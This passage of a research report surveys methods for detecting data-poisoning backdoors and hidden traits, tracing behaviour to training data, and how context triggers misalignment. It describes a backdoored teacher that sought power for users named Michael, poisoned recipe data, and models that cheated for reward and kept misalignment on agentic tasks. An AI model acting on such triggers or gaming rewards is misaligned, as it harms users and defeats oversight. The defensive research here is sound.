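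But even one case shows that a developer can miss a backdoor by training a test model only on the suspect batch and looking for changes. With the 5,000 German lists, the developer would see no change, and adding them to a larger set of similar lists would then create the backdoor.

### Forecasts before training

A model's activations may reveal a trait in the data that people can't see. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run each training example through the model before fine-tuning and average the activations at the last token. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. They use its answers to predict how it would behave after fine-tuning, with about a fifth of the computation that fine-tuning would take.

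They tried this on datasets that passed keyword and meaning-based screening but still changed a model's favourite animal, leader or place. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the favourite in question.

| Hidden favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
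| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge detected none of the four. The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but missed most of a very large change, and the New York forecast got the direction wrong. In a larger Qwen model, the panda forecast was 23.2% and the result was 63.4%. Forecasts of unsafe answers were close for insecure code (44.85% forecast, 45.40% observed) but too high for harmless instructions without safety topics (52.10% forecast, 44.85% observed).

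Even the good forecasts may overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which forecast is best. The developer also has to think of asking about a specific subject, such as pandas. And every example in these datasets came from a biased source, while real datasets are mixtures.

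Clarke's result suggests that mixtures will be hard for any method based on an average. With 5,000 poisoned lists among 105,000, the poisoned ones contribute less than 5% of the average. As clean lists are added, that share shrinks and a forecast from the average would tend towards no change, even though the actual backdoor gets stronger.

Scoring examples individually has a different weakness. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how much more probable each response is under a biased system prompt than under a neutral one. For single examples, this score correlated only weakly with the effect of one training step (0.05 to 0.27). When they grouped examples by score and trained on each group for 200 steps, the group's average score correlated strongly with the student model's movement towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85). The score is therefore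 useful for comparing large batches but poor at picking out individual bad examples. It also requires a prompt that describes the trait, so it only works for traits somebody already suspects.

Broad misalignment may be easier to forecast than arbitrary preferences. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting such misalignment from the training data and concludes that many failures look predictable for ordinary fine-tuning. It tests only datasets of 1,000 examples, and it judges the forecasts not yet reliable enough to guide which training data to select.

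### Finding a trait nobody has named

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each and records how the weights change. A trait the teacher puts into everything it writes should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills the tasks teach should vary.

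Suppose three of these updates move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average update mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.02 and 10.67) gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait now dominates. With many directions at once, the same operation is

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

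where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update and $S$ is the matrix of variances and covariances between updates. Egan and colleagues prove that $\hat{u}$ points close to the trait's direction if the trait is much more consistent across tasks than any skill and varies independently of the skills.

They tested the method on a Qwen model with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. For each task they tested, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the model's update. In the examples they report, including owls and butterflies, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the preference without harming the model's performance on the task. To identify an unknown trait, they changed the weights much further along the same direction, until the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This result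 is a little odd, because the change pushes the weights past their original position, away from the trait.

The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues used one model, rank-8 LoRA and the same system prompt for every task, which favours a consistent trait. They have not tried the method on traits that depend on a trigger. The developer also has to train on every dataset before examining the weights, so the method isn't really a way of reading data.

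Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each example and testing that model directly. This avoids having to find the trait in the text, and the tests would probably expose a teacher that praises owls whenever someone asks about animals. They would work less well for Clarke's misaligned teacher, which sought power when the user's name was Michael and otherwise behaved normally.

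## Can a behaviour be traced to the data that caused it?

Training data attribution starts from something a model already does and estimates how much particular training examples contributed to it. The question is counterfactual: how would the behaviour differ if an example had been absent or different? Let $f(w)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the model refuses a certain request. If training on the full dataset gives weights $w$, and the same training without example $z$ gives $w_{-z}$, then removing $z$ changes the behaviour by

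$$f(w_{-z}) - f(w)$$

The obvious way to measure this is to retrain without $z$, which takes one training run per example. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call this infeasible in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Even for a small fine-tuning set of 25,000 documents, at an hour per run, it would take almost three years. The results would also be noisy, because changing the random seed can easily alter a model more than removing one document does.

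Removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole data mixture are different counterfactuals. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. Most methods that need little compute estimate the effect of a tiny change in weight, while developers usually want to know what happens if they delete data.

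### Influence functions

Influence functions come from classical statistics. Suppose that example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training. If $J(w)$ is the average loss over all $n$ examples and $\ell(z, w)$ is the loss on $z$, training now minimises $J(w) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, w)$. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(w_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, w_\varepsilon) = 0$$

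Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, w) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, w)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the behaviour is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(w)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, w)$$

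Leaving $z$ out corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated change in $f$ is $-I_f(z)/n$.

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z, w)$ measures how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the weights. The Hessian $H$ measures curvature, which is how sharply the average loss over the whole dataset rises when the weights move. The same pull moves the weights further where the curvature is low. In the model with two thermometers, the curvature is zero along the line of equally good solutions, so $H$ has no inverse. Practitioners usually solve this by adding a small constant to the curvature.

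A regression with one parameter is small enough that we can check the estimated effect of removing an example by retraining exactly. Suppose a model predicts the cost of posting a parcel as $w$ pounds per kilogram. Its four training examples are a 1 kg parcel for £1, two 2 kg parcels for £2 each, and a 1 kg parcel for £6, which is a typing error. With loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, the best fit is $w = 15/10 = 1.5$. The mistyped parcel's gradient is then $1 \times (1.5 - 6) = -4.5$, and the average curvature over the four examples is $(1 + 4 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5$. The estimated change in $w$ from removing the mistyped parcel is $\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-4.5/2.5) = -0.45$.

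| Removed | Estimated $w$ | $w$ after exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| the mistyped parcel | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| one 2 kg parcel | 1.70 | 1.83 |
| both 2 kg parcels | 1.90 | 3.50 |

The first estimate is good and the last is very poor. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a parcel also removes its share of the curvature, and the two heavy parcels supply 80% of it. Adding up their exact individual effects gives 2.17, which isn't much better. In a dataset of thousands, one example's share of the curvature is usually tiny, so this error mostly disappears for single examples but not for large groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues note more generally, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, that the approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for sufficiently small changes to the model.

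### Making the estimate affordable

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Most methods treat each layer separately. EK-FAC, which many researchers use as the standard, also uses the fact that a layer's gradient at each token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. It approximates the layer's curvature mainly from two small matrices, one for each factor. For a 4,000 by 4,000 layer, the two matrices have 32 million entries in total, compared with 256 trillion in the layer's full Hessian. A method called TRAK projects the gradients onto a much smaller number of random directions. The gradient methods that need the least compute ignore the curvature and take the dot product of the two gradients.

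Berdoz and colleagues reverse the calculation. When $f$ is the loss on some output, swapping the output and the training example leaves the influence formula unchanged, because $H$ is symmetric. They therefore train one copy of the model briefly towards the output and another away from it, then find the training examples whose losses differ most between the two. This requires a loss for each training example, which takes much less compute than a gradient. In a small test on four generated passages, they removed the 20 to 100 highest-ranked blocks of text and retrained a GPT-2-style model. The loss on the passages rose more than when they removed the blocks chosen by three other methods.

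Even an exact gradient can hide the example that taught the model something. Once a model predicts a word with probability $p$ close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss on that word almost vanishes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare it with the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds:

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1 - p)\;\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

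At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is one hundredth the size of the other. Words that state a fact the model knows well therefore contribute little to the usual gradient, and averaging over a whole document reduces their contribution further.

Yu and colleagues tested attribution methods by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall (the share of the right documents it recovered) fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Each of fifty redundant documents has a small effect, but an accurate method should still rank them above irrelevant ones. Switching to log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Simple word matching did well without these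 changes because the invented names were distinctive.

### Following the whole training run

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a neural network before that. The LessWrong post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out* cites earlier research in which the estimates match the results of retraining for linear regression but match them poorly for a simple neural network.

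Trajectory-based methods replace this assumption with a record of the training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, describe the counterfactual as leaving $z$ out of one update, at step $t^*$, and keeping everything else the same. With learning rate $\eta$, the omission shifts the weights by $\eta\,\nabla \ell(z, w_{t^*})$, and each later step multiplies that shift by $I - \eta H_t$. After $T$ steps the behaviour has changed by about

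$$\eta\,\nabla f(w_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta H_t)\Big]\nabla \ell(z, w_{t^*})$$

In the parcel model, with curvature 2.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step reduces the shift to 75% of its previous size, so 6% is left after ten steps. The effect of an example therefore depends on when the model saw it. A method that uses only the final weights gives the example the same score no matter when the model saw it.

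Deng and colleagues sort the errors of these methods into three groups. The formula may not match the training procedure, the linear approximation loses accuracy at each step, and computer arithmetic is slightly unpredictable. The largest mismatch is that the formula above assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas' predictions with the results of actual retraining. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

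| Model and training data | Plain formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | Plain formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

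The AdamW formula is better in every case, but the learning rate matters about as much as the choice of formula. Larger steps make the linear approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over a long training run. Developers choose the learning rate to get a good model, so it may not be one that makes attribution accurate.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) shows that tracing through a long training run can break down numerically. It tested MAGIC, which differentiates through every update exactly, on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. On the smaller model, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative made all the scores finite, but their correlation with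 the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is near chance. Over 100-step windows on the larger model, the correlation was at least 0.86 in all four windows tested and at least 0.99 in three.

These accurate short-window scores applied only to the run they came from. Changing the seed, batch size or optimiser produced a ranking of the same blocks of text that was almost unrelated to the original ranking (correlations of −0.01 to 0.09). Attribution scores are specific to one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the model has to compute them again.

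Patterns for whole categories of data did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues then deleted one category at a time for eight passes over the data. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

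### Attribution by concept

A single test answer is often a poor stand-in for the behaviour a developer cares about. If the answer is a violent threat that happens to mention privacy law, the highest-ranked examples may be about law. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid this by choosing a different $f$. They take a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil", and measure how far the activations $a(x)$ on a test input $x$ point along it:

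$$f(w) = v \cdot a(x)$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same, so this takes as much compute as before. Kowal and colleagues show that two faster scores roughly approximate it. The first measures how far the activations for a training answer differ along $v$ from those for the answer the model would have given anyway. The second, a "vector filter", measures only the training answer's activations along $v$. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the first score and 57 with the vector filter.

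Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The full concept method reduced "evil" answers more than ordinary influence functions did. The filter was competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on data containing maths mistakes.

They also tested the filter on real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The filter usefully reduced the data needed but improved safety only slightly, because the evil score was already low without it.

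### Do the methods agree?

Methods for tracing behaviour to training data often disagree when they work in different ways, which makes it harder to trust them without retraining models to check. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks, using seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It grouped the methods into families by whether they used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity judged by a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. It then tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, only the word-based and embedding-based methods predicted each other with more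 than 65% accuracy.

Kowal and colleagues also found that the choice of target affects the scores. The concept method uses the same gradients and curvature as ordinary influence functions, but its scores mostly agreed better with the vector-based scores, which take less compute. Neither comparison shows which method is right, since methods in the same family could agree only because they share the same errors. Finding out requires changing the data and retraining the model.

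### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged a model from declining unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5% of the data and retrained OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B. Deleting the flagged examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though these changes are the closest to what the influence formula describes. Rewriting the answers in the flagged examples had large effects in the intended direction, larger than rewriting random examples.

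The experiment was repeated on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the results on HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, for the examples that EK-FAC rated most helpful to refusal. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change | Expected effect | Flagged examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | lower | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| double the weight | higher | 0.816 | 0.853 |
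| rewrite to encourage refusal | higher | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| rewrite to discourage refusal | lower | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples did more damage than deleting the supposedly helpful ones, and doubling the weight of the helpful ones lowered the score. Only the last row shows a large advantage for the flagged examples, and on another test, discouraging refusal in random examples lowered the score slightly more than discouraging it in flagged ones (0.520 compared with 0.567). Rewriting also adds new data, so its success suggests that influence scores are good for choosing which examples to rewrite, but doesn't show that the original examples caused the model's behaviour.

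Deletion did no better on a larger scale. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained version of OLMo-3 7B on 25,000 documents and picked seven behaviours that were stronger afterwards, including political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, this worked no better than removing random documents. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model use phrases like "your feelings are valid" less, even though only about 0.2% of the documents contained them.

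Training on coding problems alone also brought out the behaviours, though some more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of them were already in the midtrained model as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat data would bring them out. If so, the methods were searching the wrong dataset.

The methods did better when the researchers deliberately put the cause in the training data. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made 18.72% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then used each method to select 6,000 documents to remove.

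| Method | Risky documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| probe trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| language model reading each document | 5,837 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky documents than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment, so the documents can't all have been equally harmful. The best method was to read the data, which worked because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. Reading would presumably fail on the number lists that carry a hidden trait.

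Matlin and colleagues describe a similar result for toxic language in pretraining. In a 2025 experiment on a model with 160 million parameters, removing the top 10% of documents by influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Penalising specific toxic tokens, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Whole documents seem to have been too coarse a unit, much as Yu and colleagues found with facts.

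### What attribution can add to a safety argument

Attribution is most useful in a safety argument when it leads to a claim that developers can test, such as that removing certain training examples will stop a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears when they remove those examples and retrain, but persists when they remove random examples instead, they have good evidence that the change works for that model. Matlin and colleagues add that a successful change still doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it. An influence score without retraining is much weaker evidence, because deleting examples has often failed to have the effect that the scores predicted.

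The analysis also requires the training data, and ideally checkpoints and a log of the run. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally has only its own examples. If a behaviour comes from pretraining, as Rosser and Lee suspect it did in their experiment, the company won't find the source by ranking its own data.

Behaviours are harder to trace when several examples cause them jointly, because it is less clear what counts as the cause. Removing either the poisoned number lists or the clean ones would have prevented the backdoor that made a model answer Michael in German, so in the counterfactual sense both caused it, although a developer would only want to blame the poisoned lists. When examples are duplicated, removing any one copy changes little, so each gets a low score even if the copies together fully determine the behaviour. Testing groups of examples directly would solve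 this, but a dataset of 25,000 documents has $2^{25{,}000}$ possible groups, so someone has to guess which ones to try.

Someone also has to choose $f$, usually after noticing the behaviour. OpenAI looked for the source of ChatGPT's goblin habit only after it had spread through the company's products. Concept methods relax this requirement a little, because a developer can screen data for "evil" before the model gives any evil answers, but the developer still has to suspect that it might. Attribution also ranks only the examples in the dataset. If the drone's landing detector fails in the rain because nobody recorded a wet landing, the method will still return a list of the most influential dry landings.

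## How do deployment inputs change what a trained model does?

Once developers release a model with fixed weights $w$, it computes $y = h_w(x)$, so only the input $x$ can change its behaviour, apart from any random sampling of the output. Training fits $h_w$ to the training examples, but the function also returns an output for every other input it can receive.

### Unfamiliar inputs to a classifier

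An input lies outside the training distribution if the population behind the training data would rarely or never produce it. Most classifiers have no way to decline such an input. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs by weight alone. Training on animals of 2 to 40 kg gave it this formula for the probability that an animal weighing $m$ kilograms is a dog:

$$p(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m-10)/2}}$$

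A 12 kg animal gets a probability of 0.73, which reflects reasonable uncertainty. A 400 kg horse gets 0. followed by more than eighty 9s, because the score keeps rising with weight and the only other label is "cat". The probability depends on the animal's distance from the boundary between the two labels and doesn't indicate whether the training set included anything like a horse.

An input can also be unfamiliar only because it combines familiar features in a new way. In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the training images included white patches and the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, but never a patch on any of those four digits. After training on poisoned and clean images together, the network classified most patched images of those digits as 7s, an error that a test set without patches would not have revealed.

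### A language model's input is its whole context

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from its context, which is all the text it has in front of it at that moment. For a reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$ in a context $c$,

$$p_w(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_w(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The context usually starts with the system prompt and continues with the conversation so far. Many applications add documents from a search, results from tools such as a web browser, and memory (notes saved from earlier conversations). Each token of the reply joins the context for the next one, so an early difference can affect everything after it. Two people who type the same question into the same chatbot may give the model very different inputs.

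Developers mark which parts of the context come from the operator, the user or a tool, and train the model to treat them differently. But the model learns this treatment from data, and its architecture doesn't enforce it. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore affect the next word as much as a sentence in the system prompt.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from its context, which is called in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give GPT-3 two lines stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". The model's most probable next word is "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares the examples to temporary training data, since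 the weights stay frozen and only the network's internal activations change as it processes the prompt.

Researchers have two main explanations. The one that Xie and colleagues propose is that the model infers what kind of text it is continuing. If $k$ stands for a possible kind of text, such as a list of nationalities or a short biography, the prediction is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable each is given the context:

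$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_k p(y \mid k, c)\; p(k \mid c)$$

The kind of text can also be a role. Suppose a model could be continuing the words of a reckless adviser, with a prior probability of 0.01, or those of an ordinary assistant. A prompt then arrives that is 500 times likelier in a conversation with the reckless adviser. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 500 \approx 5.05, \qquad p(\text{reckless} \mid c) = \frac{5.05}{1 + 5.05} \approx 0.83$$

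If the reckless adviser gives harmful advice half the time and the ordinary assistant never does, the prompt raises the rate of harmful advice from 0.5% to about 42% without changing the model's weights.

The change can also come suddenly. If each example in the prompt is eight times as likely under the reckless role as otherwise, the probability of that role goes from 1% to 7%, 39%, 84% and 98% over four examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a persona, such as a psychopath, then asked whether it would say certain things. As the number of examples grew, its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Adding steering vectors to the model's activations also shifted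 the curve, as a change in the prior would. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out data, averaged over five personas.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on held-out steering strengths for the same personas, so the result doesn't show that the formula can predict an unfamiliar persona. They also had to give each example less weight than the one before, whereas exact Bayesian inference would weight independent examples equally.

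Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor learns from the prompt in this way if each training document comes from one hidden concept and the examples distinguish the concepts clearly enough to outweigh the prompt's unnatural format. Small networks trained on synthetic documents behaved as expected, including in their sensitivity to the order of examples. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language, although small transformers can closely approximate exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

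Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the theory on data whose order carries no information. If a Bayesian forecaster gives the next item a 70% chance of being positive, its expected forecast for the item after that must also be 70%. So if its forecast would rise to 80% after a positive, it must fall to about 47% after a negative, since 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 47 is about 70. Language models violated this condition, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian theory requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out the exact theory, but an approximate version could still predict behaviour well, as it did for Bigelow and colleagues.

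The other main explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples while it reads them. Take a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and makes one step of gradient descent on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big) \cdot x \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

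A simplified attention layer also computes the right-hand side. Attention is the part of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, that compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up their contents, weighted by how well each matches. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent reaches $w = 2$ and predicts 6 for $x = 3$. The attention layer gets the same answer without calculating $w$, by computing 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

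According to *Context Collapse* (2026), small transformers trained on regression problems give outputs close to those of gradient descent and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that learning from a prompt also resembles fine-tuning in several respects on real language tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that much of this evidence comes from models trained specifically to learn from examples, or from hand-chosen weights unlike those of real models. In LLaMA-7B, which had ordinary pretraining, in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how they reacted to the order of the examples and how they changed the output probabilities. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) adds that it is unclear how much models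 learn from the examples at all in tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment.

The regression results fit both explanations, because ridge regression gives the same predictions as Bayesian inference when the noise and the prior on the weights are both Gaussian. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that deep transformers carry out inference gradually, layer by layer. If so, one explanation could describe the result of the computation and the other its steps. Under either explanation, text that a model receives during deployment, which no developer has reviewed, can affect its behaviour much as training data does.

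### Conditional misalignment

Fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to a particular kind of context. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026), models that seemed to have avoided emergent misalignment, or recovered from it, still gave broadly harmful answers when a prompt resembled the bad training examples.

In the clearest case, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipe requests. In 20% of the examples, the answer was a fish or seafood dish with a dangerous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. The other 80% were safe recipes without fish. The researchers then asked the usual eight open-ended questions in two versions, one generic and one that mentioned fish or the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to the generic versions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for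 a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. None of these questions was a recipe request, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes. In GPT-4.1, the misalignment was less confined to questions that mentioned fish or the sea, and some answers to generic questions were misaligned even when only 10% of the training recipes were harmful.

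The safe recipes matched the bad ones in everything except the fish, so they could have taught the model exactly which feature to associate with harm. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which looks nothing like it. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. A system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and to 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

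The averages hide some odd patterns. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment sometimes fell as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. To check this, the researchers trained six copies of the model on each of several mixtures, and the differences were too large to be explained by the random seed.

The trigger needn't be about code either. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mixture that included bad security advice, gave misaligned answers more often when the question ended with an everyday request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

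Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces the loss by changing both the model's general tendencies and its behaviour in contexts like those of the bad examples. Benign data counteracts the general change, but if it contains no code, it does little to change how the model behaves around code.

The same paper revises an earlier result about intent. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, models seemed unaffected by training on insecure code that users had requested as teaching material. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples also gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when the researchers put the questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. So an innocent reason for the code reduced the misalignment,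 but in GPT-4.1, a similar context in the prompt could trigger what remained.

### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment might try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Without a system prompt, the rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and the misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

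This repair worked much better than diluting the data. The 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, from three copies of the model that each answered eight questions 100 times. But a team that tested without the coding prompt would have concluded that nothing was left. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of benign examples.

MacDiarmid and colleagues got a more worrying result in experiments that were closer to a company's real training. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat for reward. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions with tools.

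### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a bad behaviour from spreading by requesting it during training. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples and leaves it out during deployment. One explanation is that the instruction makes the bad reply more likely under the model's own predictions. The usual loss has only a small gradient on words to which the model already assigns high probability, so training would change the model's character less.

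Requesting a trait during training can largely keep a model from learning that trait, with little effect on others learned from the same data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which the training data rewarded replies that were both playful and brief. Adding a request for brevity during training produced a model that was almost as playful as one trained normally, but hardly any briefer than it was before training.

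Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method on insecure code and found almost no misalignment in the finished model by default. But "You are evil" brought the misalignment back fairly easily, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model inoculated against several kinds of bad advice. Its answers were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

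The second figure should be interpreted with care because a prompt that asks for a malicious assistant also directly requests misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues avoided this problem by testing innocent prompts. One such prompt, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced substantial misalignment in inoculated GPT-4.1 models, but not in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

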